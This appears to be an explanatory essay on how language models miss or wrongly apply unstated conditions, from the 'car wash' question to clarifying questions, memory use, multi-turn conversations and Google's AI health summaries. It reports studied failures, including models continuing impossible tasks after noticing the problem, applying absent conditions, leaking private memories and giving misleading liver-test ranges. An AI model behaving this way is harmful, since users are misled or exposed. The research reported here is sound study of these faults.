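A few days later Opper, a company that gives developers access to many firms' models, put the question to 53 models with no other instructions and made them choose between driving and walking. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose driving, the right answer, on a single run. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 15 were right some of the time and 33 were never right. The usual reasons given for walking were that the distance was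 short and that walking saves fuel. Some right answers were just as poorly reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but chose walking each time.

An online survey platform put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. As Wunderlich points out, these people had two buttons and no time to think, so the figure probably reflects hurried reading more than ignorance about car washes.

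Online discussion of the question soon turned to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted programs to plan by logical deduction, and found that stating what each action changes was not enough. In one of their proofs, they had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Almost every action leaves almost everything unchanged, so the list of such assumptions soon becomes unmanageable. Philosophers later used the name for the broader puzzle of how anyone picks out the few facts that matter to a decision without first going through the rest. The car wash question involves both versions, because walking there leaves the car at home, and a model has to pick out that decisive fact from everything else it could consider about cars. Language models don't reason from a list of axioms, but nothing in their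 training guarantees that the decisive fact will outweigh a more conspicuous one.

### Distance against purpose

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance and the purpose each count. They used seven models whose internal numbers are public, which let them compute the probability of each answer directly. After the question they appended the word "Final:" and calculated

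s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.3 means "walk" is about ten times as probable as "drive". The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the sensible answer does depend on the distance.

In all seven models, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, but from a lower starting point. If the need for the car had governed the answer, the car-wash score would have stayed below zero at every distance, and its graph would have been flat. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so "walk" was still more than a hundred times as probable as "drive" for the car wash. Among the distances tested, "drive" first became the more probable answer at 5 kilometres for coffee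 and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for the car was therefore one consideration among others, and it lowered this model's score by 2.9 on average, which was too little to change the answer on a short trip.

Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car-wash question. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance. Its preference for walking was already weak, at only 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift took the car-wash score below zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the two considerations affect this model in the same way as the others, and that only its starting balance differs.

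That conclusion can be challenged, since a user needs only the right answer, and being surer about driving 10 kilometres than 50 metres is not an error. But in Wunderlich's test, which asked for a reason along with the choice, the same model chose driving, the right answer, in only one run out of ten.

The seven models wrote no reasoning before their answers, which may have put them at a disadvantage. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" setting off. Opper's results only partly support this. The reasoning version of Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten and the version without reasoning was never right, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only two times out of ten.

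### Five kinds of condition

The car wash is one famous question. To find out how far the fault extends, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday choices and ran each one ten times on 14 models. Most scenarios set an option's obvious appeal against an unstated condition. The option might be near, quick or cheap, or its name might fit the problem, as when someone who needs a tyre repaired considers a petrol station. A petrol station is relevant because it has to do with cars, but it isn't useful if it doesn't repair tyres.

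The unstated conditions fall into five families. Presence conditions require an object to be at the destination, as a car must be at the car wash. Capability conditions require the chosen method to be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa home on foot. Validity conditions require the plan to meet its preconditions, which rules out driving on a flat tyre. Scope conditions require the business to offer the service, and procedural conditions cover opening hours and necessary steps.

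On the 142 basic prompts in which a condition applied, the models were right 84 per cent of the time on average. They averaged 61.5 per cent for presence conditions and between 82 and 93 per cent for the other families. In 19 scenarios with three strengths of attraction, accuracy rose from 70 per cent at the strongest to 84 per cent at the weakest. This is consistent with the distance scores.

Another 141 prompts removed the condition, for example by sending the user to the car wash for a gift card. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these than on the prompts with a condition, and average accuracy was 74 per cent. Some of the models' correct answers may have come from a tendency to choose the more cautious action. This remains uncertain because the rewriting changed much besides the condition, including the prompts' length, which differed by ten words on average.

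### Why a model that always says "drive" looks perfect

A chatbot that always answers "drive" when asked whether to walk or drive would get the car-wash question right and score full marks on any test made up of similar questions, but it would also wrongly tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions, with the two versions in each pair differing by one small edit. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry, which changes the better choice. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the right action in each version and two auditors agreed that nothing else had changed. They finalized the pairs before testing any of the ten models on them.

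Driving is the cautious choice in the car-wash case, because it works whether or not the car is needed. Let pA be the share of answers in which a model makes the cautious choice when the condition holds, and pR the share in which it makes that choice after the edit has removed the condition. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A model that is always right in both versions has a selectivity of 1 − 0 = 1. The chatbot that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that always says "walk" (0 − 0) or tosses a coin (0.5 − 0.5). GPT-5.4 made the cautious choice 92 per cent of the time when the condition held and 31 per cent when it did not, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters scored about 0.87.

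| | pA: condition holds | pR: condition removed | Selectivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Imaginary chatbot that always makes the cautious choice | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The usual kind of test reports only pA. Accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2, and the difference between the two figures is

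pA − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

The usual test therefore overstates a model's performance whenever the model applies absent conditions (pR) more often than it misses conditions that hold (1 − pA), as all ten models did. GPT-5.4's accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.805 when the second version is also counted. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that held, but it ranked only fourth in selectivity because it applied absent conditions 18 per cent of the time.

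The models mostly missed presence conditions, the car-wash type. When the condition held, they chose correctly 73 per cent of the time for this family and at least 92 per cent of the time for each of the others. GPT-5.4 was right on only 47 per cent of the presence questions but on practically all the rest. Over-application varied less, from 19 to 28 per cent across the families. A sentence stating the condition helped the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher with such a sentence than with an irrelevant one of similar length.

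Marina Danilevsky, another researcher whom IBM quotes, says the car-wash question no longer works as a test because models have learned the answer from Reddit. Two undated polls that Opper ran after its first test suggest that many had not. Walking got 36 of 49 models' votes in Opper's *I want to wash my car* and won by 22 to 12 in a smaller poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*. Learning one famous answer may also not help much with similar questions. In July 2026, Li and colleagues asked their ten models whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose driving 46 per cent of the time on average.

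The human score is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. Selectivity also counts missed and wrongly applied conditions equally, although one error can do more harm than the other. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to the car wash has to go home for the car. A developer might reasonably accept some wrongly applied conditions in exchange for fewer missed ones, but the usual test would not show how often users were getting them.

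Automatic grading can hide the problem further. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 96 correct answers to questions that lacked a condition, but told it the condition included in the other version of each question. It marked 95 of them wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it marked all 96 correct. A grader told what a test is about may therefore penalise models for correctly treating a condition as absent.

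### Assuming that every smoker wants to quit

Chatbots sometimes wrongly apply a condition because they assume something about the user, and this can do more harm than wasting a little petrol. Suppose an assistant treats every query about cigarettes as a wish to quit. A tester could try it on two messages: "I'm out of cigarettes and want to stop. What should I buy?" and "I'm out of cigarettes and want more. What should I buy?" If it recommends nicotine patches both times, it would get full marks on a test that used only the first message. On the pair, its selectivity is zero, the same as for an assistant that never mentions quitting.

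A company that wanted to improve public health might run only the first kind of test, since it would worry most about failing someone who is trying to quit smoking. Any change that made the assistant recommend patches more readily would then look like progress. The company wouldn't see the effect on a customer who wanted a packet of cigarettes, or on a journalist who asked what a packet costs and got advice on cravings.

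Selectivity measures whether a model uses a fact that the query states or implies. If one person wants to quit smoking and another wants to buy cigarettes, but both type only "cigarettes", an assistant that knows nothing else about them can't tell them apart, so its selectivity is zero. Selectivity can't show how well a model handles facts it could learn only by asking the user.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

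Kévin could get his car washed by driving, but some requests cannot succeed whatever the user does. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 such requests. In one, a shopper plans to pay for 280 yuan of groceries with 28 amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. The supermarket won't take the tokens, but a model may start calculating because the request includes their face value and a discount on purchases over 200 yuan. The shopper wrongly assumes that the supermarket accepts the tokens, much as Kaplan's customer wrongly assumed that some departments sold knives, and a reply giving any amount of change would confirm the mistake.

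Wu and colleagues call the pull of such details salience bias, and they found that models did worse on prompts with more numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining the task in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent, and eight of the 12 models in fewer than 30 per cent. These rates do not show how often chatbots fail in daily use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed and had another model rewrite those whose problem was too easy to spot.

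The models rank very differently on the two sets of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested on pairs, but came tenth of 12 on the impossible requests. GPT-5.4 was ninth of ten on the pairs and fourth on the impossible requests. Some models may find it easier to choose between two offered actions than to tell a user that the whole plan won't work. DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed the problem early but continued with the task in 33 per cent of its answers, more than twice as often as it declined.

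GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, noticed the problem but carried on more often than any other model, in 44 per cent of its answers. In another 27 per cent, it noticed the problem and declined, so it carried on in about 62 per cent of the answers where it spotted the problem early. Wu and colleagues give a figure of 86 per cent, but their calculation leaves out the answers in which the model noticed the problem and declined.

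The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but that the misleading details suppress it. When they asked four models about the impossible step by itself, the models judged it correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. However, they tested only requests where the model had already noticed the problem, so the result doesn't establish that a model had the knowledge when it never raised the problem.

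GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both announced in April 2026, are the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these studies. Later models may do better, but the paired questions suggest that they would need to improve both at noticing unstated conditions and at not applying absent ones. Claude Opus 4.6 missed none of the conditions in those questions but applied absent ones almost a fifth of the time.

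### Why prompting fixes often fail elsewhere

If a model knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, a prompt that makes it think about the purpose of the trip first might be enough to get the right answer. Jo tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs for each. With no extra instructions, the model never recommended driving, which was the correct answer. When it had to work through four headings used in job-interview coaching (situation, task, action and result), it recommended driving in 17 runs. When the prompt instead gave it facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, it did so in only six. With both the headings and the facts, it did so in 19.

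Jo attributes the improvement to the "task" heading. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as involving the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it described the task as getting the person there. Jo's explanation is plausible because once the reply says the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" is likely to follow.

The same process can also lock in a mistake. Jo works on InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, and found that it told users to walk even though its instructions contained the four headings. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), compared a ten-line prompt with the program's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the short prompt gave the right answer in all 100 runs. The full instructions did so in none of 20 runs with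 one user profile and six of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model began with the wrong answer ("Short answer: Walk"), worked through the headings, and finished by telling the user to drive.

But that reply came from a separate manual test, and the main results fit the explanation less well. In the 20 runs without a right answer, no reply mentioned that the car had to be there, so the reasoning was missing, not just late. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Either instruction could have interfered, and Jo did not test them separately. The follow-up did not include a run of Sonnet 4.6 without the headings, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the perfect score.

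Both of Jo's studies used a single question whose right answer was always "drive", so a prompt that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have looked like a complete success. Wu and colleagues' test had a similar limitation. Telling models to check first whether a task was possible raised the share of impossible requests that GLM-5.1 identified and declined from 26 to 57 per cent. But the test contained no possible requests, so a model that called every task impossible would have scored 100 per cent.

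Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, using both versions of each pair. The prompts told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal required, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt produced an improvement that was unlikely to be due to chance. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity slightly, by 0.04. For GPT-5.4, listing conditions barely changed accuracy when a condition held, but it increased over-application by 5 percentage points, perhaps because the prompt pushes the model to come up with conditions.

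Another prompt asked the models to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's rate of applying conditions that did not hold rose by 31 percentage points, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy when the condition did hold hardly changed, so the usual test would have shown no harm.

An overall improvement can also hide a decline on some prompts. Instructing Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share of the 500 prompts it answered correctly in all ten runs from 51 to 58 per cent. But the share fell from 67 to 57 per cent on the basic prompts where a condition applied, which the instruction was meant to help with. GPT-5.4 improved on prompts both with and without a condition, so over-application doesn't explain why its improvement disappeared on the pairs. Li and colleagues say they cannot identify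 the reason, because the two tests differed in wording, answer format and scoring.

Given Jo's point about order, the answer format may be part of the reason. On the pairs, the models had to give their choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that didn't reason beforehand had to choose before it could list anything. Breaking the goal into steps raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points when a condition held, although the model had been missing about 8 per cent of those conditions. DeepSeek R1, the only model with a reliable gain, reasons before it replies. But so does GPT-OSS-120B, and its selectivity fell by 0.06 with the same prompt, though this could be due to chance. Testing Jo's four headings on the pairs, with the answer first and then last, would separate the effect of order from a general push towards caution.

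## Missing details about the user, and when to ask for them

Common sense is enough to work out that a car has to be at the car wash, but not whether someone who types "cigarettes" wants to smoke or to quit. A search engine or chatbot has to guess that detail, find it in stored data or ask the user.

A missing detail is often harder to notice than an ambiguous word. Huang and colleagues named their study of underspecified questions after a real search query, "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The word "championship" is ambiguous, but a program could list the competitions it might refer to. The query also lacks a year, and no word in it shows that one is missing. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, while the recorded answer was Manchester City.

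How a detail goes missing also matters. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks for AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. The agents sometimes noticed when a detail was deleted outright, but when a vague phrase replaced it, such as "the file" for a named file, they often made a confident wrong assumption, perhaps because the sentence still looked complete.

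People often carry on without asking, too. In a building task in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), a builder heard "the same thing", started work without checking what it meant, and later found that much of the work had to be mirrored. People in the study rarely asked about unclear wording directly, while language models sometimes did.

### Well-sourced answers to a different question

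A deep research agent plans a series of searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues tested how such agents handle queries that leave something out. To find out what people omit, they collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers, who had reworded each unsuccessful query until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. The missing information included a limit of scope, such as a period, place or population, in 45 per cent of these cases, a precise technical term in 37 per cent, and a preference about the answer in 33 per cent.

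The researchers then had a language model strip the same kinds of detail from 886 questions in three public test sets. Three agents answered the complete and stripped versions, and another model graded every answer by how well it covered the needs in the complete question. Removing all three kinds of detail reduced coverage by 26 to 65 per cent, depending on the agent and the test set. On one set of scholarly questions, the score of DR Tulu, a small model trained for this work, fell from 0.79 to 0.29. Removing only the scope lowered it to 0.62, and replacing only the technical terms with generic words lowered it to 0.57. Removing preferences usually lowered scores less, although only 27 questions in that set had any to remove.

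One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with the inhaled drug tranexamic acid. When the question didn't mention the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. Some omissions did no harm. An answer about how methotrexate treats eczema got full marks even when the question no longer specified moderate-to-severe cases, because the agent covered those anyway.

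The agents did not start inventing more when the question left out details. The share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims stayed at about 50 per cent for DR Tulu and went from 71 to 69 per cent for GPT-5.4, a change that could be due to chance. An agent with a vaguer question still finds real documents and can report them as accurately as before, but the documents are about something else, so checking the citations would not reveal the problem. The measure covers only cited claims from two of the three agents, so it would miss inventions in uncited sentences. About half of DR Tulu's citations failed the check even when the question was complete.

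Some of the lost coverage was unavoidable because no agent could have deduced the tonsillectomy, but the agents could have asked for the missing details. When all the details were removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 per cent of runs, and the other two agents did so in 2 per cent or fewer. In 48 to 93 per cent of runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their search queries used fewer of the user's words and more words found in neither the question nor the documents retrieved so far. Wen and colleagues infer that the agents were filling the gaps with whatever their training made likely.

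### Knowing how much is missing

The August 2026 tests in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* measured whether models can tell how much they need to ask. Huang and colleagues gave models logic puzzles with up to four facts missing and had them choose how many were missing. The models hardly ever chose zero, but their accuracy fell below half once two or more facts were missing. With two missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high.

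The models were worse at choosing which facts to request. None picked exactly the right set in more than 40 per cent of puzzles with two facts missing, or in more than 20 per cent with three. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. They could solve the puzzles once they had all the facts, so the difficulty was in choosing what to ask for. A poor first question did surprisingly little harm. For 12 of 14 models, runs in which only the second question asked for a needed fact ended with enough information almost as often as runs in which the first question did. Many runs failed because the model stopped asking too soon.

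These models almost always recognised that something was missing, while the research agents mostly showed no sign of noticing. One likely reason is that the puzzle test asked the models how much was missing. Su and Cardie found the same contrast in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026). Models can often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but still answer it without comment. Adding retrieved text to the prompt made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is a problem for chatbots that search before replying, because retrieved pages may make a question look settled when only the user can settle it. Training may also discourage questions, since the people who rate chatbots' replies tend to prefer direct answers.

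The rewriting experiment described earlier suggests that supplying the missing details helps, although the rewriting model might have leaked the correct answers. To check for this, Huang and colleagues had a different model answer the rewritten questions and measured how many words the questions and answers shared. The overlap stayed very low, which rules out copied words but not subtler hints. On two collections of harder questions, scores rose by 9 to 17 points but still ended between 42 and 52 per cent, so missing details explain only some of the failures.

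### Guess, state an assumption, cover both or ask

When a query leaves out details that affect the answer, a chatbot can guess, state an assumption and answer on that basis, cover several readings in one reply, or ask the user. The best choice depends on how likely each reading is and how serious each mistake would be.

Suppose that 55 per cent of people who type "cigarettes" want to buy them and 45 per cent want to quit, leaving the journalist aside. A reply scores 1 if it gives the user what they want and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing that the user wants to buy is then worth 0.55 on average. Asking leads to the right answer every time but costs the user some time and patience. If that cost is c, asking is worth 1 − c, and it beats guessing when

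1 − c > 0.55, or c < 0.45

A reply that covers both readings gives each user the answer they want, plus some text they don't need. If that reply is worth 0.8 to either user, it is always better than guessing. The assistant should then ask if c, the value lost by asking, is less than 0.2, and otherwise cover both readings.

Stating an assumption can do better than either. The assistant might write "I'm assuming you want to buy cigarettes. Tell me if you'd rather quit", and then answer. The buyers get full value, while those who want to quit pay a cost r to correct it:

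0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (1 − r) = 1 − 0.45r

If making a correction takes as much effort as answering a question, stating an assumption is better than asking, because only 45 per cent of users have to make one. But it works only if users read the assumption and the chatbot handles the correction well. In Wen and colleagues' tests, no user was there to correct the agents. In three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more coverage than agents that noticed nothing missing, perhaps because they tended to state assumptions when the gap was large.

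The value of information is decision theorists' term for the gain from learning something before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In the example, asking is worth 1 before subtracting c, and covering both readings is worth 0.8, so the information is worth 0.2 and the assistant should ask only if c is less than 0.2.

Researchers have built this rule into chatbots. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a model propose several things the user might mean, estimate the value of its best question and its best immediate answer, and ask only if the question is worth more, even after a penalty for asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or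 beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in all four.

The example so far treats every wrong answer as equally bad. Now suppose that one searcher in 100 wants to quit but is severely allergic to the adhesive in patches, and that recommending patches to this person does enough harm to cancel out 30 good answers. Any reply that leads to patches without checking for the allergy loses 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 on average.

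| Response | Value without the allergy | Value with the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "buy" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Assume "buy" and say so | 1 − 0.45r | 0.70 − 0.45r |
| Cover both readings | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Ask "buy or quit?" | 1 − c | 0.70 − c |
| Ask about purpose and allergies | 1 − c | 1 − c |

Covering both readings now does worse than guessing "buy", which never mentions patches. The short question beats that guess only if the penalty for asking it is below 0.15. The longer question is worth asking if its penalty is no more than 0.45, although that penalty is probably higher because the user has more to answer. One rare danger has therefore made the longer question more valuable and the short one less valuable. A clear warning beside the patches might prevent most of the harm without any question, if the user reads it.

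Tests with simulated users give some idea of how much asking helps. Pu and colleagues gave agents 100 tasks with details removed and counted a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47 per cent when it couldn't ask questions and 78 per cent when it could. All five models gained at least 21 percentage points. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of its runs and gained the least per question, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in only half. On software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79 per cent of the underspecified tasks without help. It rarely asked questions when it could, and having the option didn't improve its results.

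How often the agents asked questions also depended on how available the user seemed. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was sitting there waiting to help, but 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. The improvement in its score for partial progress also fell, from 26 to 17 points. The simulated user always knew the missing detail, but a real user may not know it or may not realise that it matters, as when a patient fails to mention a symptom.

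A question is also less disruptive if work can continue in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that rely on one person for help with several tasks. Searching for a missing detail leaves that person free to help with other tasks, while an agent that asks can work on something else until the reply comes.

### Memory in place of a question

A saved note can make a question unnecessary. If the assistant has a note that a user last week set a date to quit smoking, the chance that he wants to quit might be 0.95. A guess is then worth 0.95, so asking is worthwhile only if it lowers the value of the answer by less than 0.05. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all keep memories between conversations. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) lists the advantages as continuity, less repetition for the user, and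 answers that fit the user's history.

These advantages are plausible, but there is less evidence of better answers than of misuse. In Jo's car-wash tests, facts about the user helped only some of the time, which shows that a model can have the decisive fact and not use it.

Models can also use a stored fact when it doesn't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for audio to help her sleep. The software searches her saved preferences for similar text and finds that she likes music with a strong rhythm, so the model may recommend fast tracks. The same fault puts patches under "cigarettes", since the preference is on topic but doesn't suit her purpose. A note about quitting smoking could cause similar trouble if the user was later writing an article and asked the price of a packet of cigarettes.

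*OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this kind of over-application, along with flattery and needless repetition of personal facts. All the models did best with no memory. But a chatbot without memories can't misuse them, so a test that measures only misuse is bound to favour it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead shows users replies that draw on their memories in different ways, and trains a scoring model on which replies they prefer. The scoring model can then reward helpful uses of memory as well as penalise intrusive ones.

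Chatbots also infer details that users never gave. In an example from *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a man talks about clothing design and other stereotypically female hobbies, and Gemma 2, a small model from Google, treats him as a woman. For some groups, such assumptions persisted even when users had described themselves differently at the start of the conversation. Users can delete a wrong note from a visible profile, but they may never learn that the model has made such an assumption.

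Memory also poses a privacy risk, because a chatbot may carry over something the user revealed for a different purpose. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses a test called CIMemories, which pairs invented user profiles with tasks such as applying for a bank loan, and labels the facts that would be inappropriate to share, such as medical history. Further training meant to make a model more helpful can make it worse at withholding such facts. It might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. If the chatbot asks for details instead, the user can decide what to reveal for the current task.

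### What a correction can repair

A user who gets nicotine patches can supply the missing detail by replying that he wants cigarettes. But chatbots handle details less well when users add them later than when users give them at the start.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several messages. One conversation opened with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user added later how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39 per cent lower on average than when the whole request came at once. When the researchers put the same pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95 per cent of their original score, so the rewording was not the main cause of the lower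 scores.

The models' best runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had the details, make assumptions about what was missing, and then rely on their own earlier answers. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Real users reveal their needs less mechanically than the simulated user did, but Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because the simulated user eventually supplied everything needed.

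Newer models still do worse when details arrive gradually. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Their scores fell by 14 to 22 points out of 100, with Luna losing the least. GPT-4o lost 19 points in this study and about 28 in the original, so the newer models' smaller losses may be partly due to differences in set-up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop in question answering, even when the models could search for documents.

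In the replication, the researchers also tested how a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer. They replaced those replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51 per cent of the failed conversations now succeeded, but 15 per cent of the successful ones failed. Earlier replies can therefore mislead a model, but they can also contain work it needs.

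When a chatbot has misunderstood a user, starting a new conversation with everything in one message may work better than repeating all the details at the end of the old one. In Laban and colleagues' tests, repeating the details raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59 to 77 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when the request was complete from the start. Developers can also train models on requests that arrive in pieces. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) reports that training on split maths problems carried over to other material.

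The content of a correction matters too. "I want to buy them, not quit" gives the chatbot information it could not have known. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models revised their answers better with users' comments than without them, by 6 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. An objection without an explanation gives a model less information. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), which tested how models respond when a user challenges an answer, one model corrected 62 to 70 per cent of its wrong answers to answerable questions. Claude corrected 12 to 24 per cent, kept its wrong answer more than half the time, and otherwise gave a new wrong one. According to research cited in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), models can often fix an error once they have its location, so pointing to the exact mistake can help.

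Even a clear correction can fail or make an answer worse. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes models that ignore the correction, spoil correct parts of the answer, or make the requested change and then introduce errors further on. Similar problems occur when programmers add requirements one at a time. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), 40 to 73 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, lost behaviour that had worked earlier in an eight-turn conversation, and later turns rarely restored it.

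Unreliable correction weakens the case for stating an assumption. If a correction costs 0.2 and works only two times in three, the assumption that the user wants to buy is worth

0.55 + 0.45 × (2/3 − 0.2) = 0.76

which is less than the 0.8 for covering both readings, before the allergy comes into it.

Users can correct only what they notice. The man who wanted cigarettes sees at once that he has been offered a patch instead. Someone who commissions a research report may have to read all of it before finding that it answers a broader question than intended, and may then lack the technical term that would fix the query. The student who hears that it is too late to drop a course has no reason to object if she has never heard of an incomplete grade. A correction can also come too late to help, as it does for a customer who opened a box of patches before learning that the shop takes back only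 sealed ones.

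## Missing context in AI answers about health

People who look up a blood test result can't easily tell what an answer leaves out. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that when people asked Google for the normal range for liver blood tests, the results opened with an AI Overview, a summary that Google's language model Gemini writes from web pages. According to the news site Storyboard18, the summary listed figures without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Gregory (2026), the Guardian's health editor, wrote in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that experts found this "dangerous" and "alarming" because people with serious liver disease could wrongly think they were healthy.

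A laboratory usually sets a normal range by testing healthy people and taking the values that cover about 95 per cent of them. The range therefore depends on the people tested and the laboratory's equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the upper limit for a liver enzyme is 50 for men and 35 for women. A woman whose result is 42 reads in an AI answer that anything up to 50 is normal, so she doesn't call her doctor. That limit is correct for men, who are about half the people who might ask, but her result is above the limit for women.

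The Guardian had reported a different kind of fault nine days earlier. Its *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) describes an overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty foods. Specialists said that doctors normally advise the opposite and that following the overview could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). The advice was wrong for these patients, and adding their age or sex would not have corrected it. A fact-checker with a medical textbook would catch this error but might pass every figure in the liver summary, which Gregory also calls "bogus".

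### What Google changed

Google removed the overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo tried both two days after the Guardian reported the removal and found only short excerpts from ordinary search results. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) points out that the removal covered specific phrases, not health searches as a whole. The Guardian still got overviews by typing "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range", using the abbreviation for liver function test, according to a passage quoted on the blog skybrian-links. Someone copying the abbreviation from a lab report would probably type something similar.

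A Google spokesperson declined to comment on individual removals but said that the company acts when summaries lack context or break its policies, IBTimes UK reports. Google also said that it works on "broad improvements", according to Tom's Guide, but outsiders can't easily check whether it made them. Google has not withdrawn the feature from health searches. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions from the United States and got an overview for 96.4 per cent of them.

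### Why a supported claim can still lack context

Google says that top web results back up its AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) by running 55,393 trending searches on 19 subjects between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. It did so for 65 per cent of searches phrased as questions and 9.5 per cent of other searches.

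The researchers had a language model split each overview into individual factual claims and compare them with the full text of the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0 per cent lacked support. About 7 per cent did not appear in the cited pages, and for another 4 per cent the pages contradicted the claim or each other. Two people checked 100 of the model's judgements and agreed with 98.

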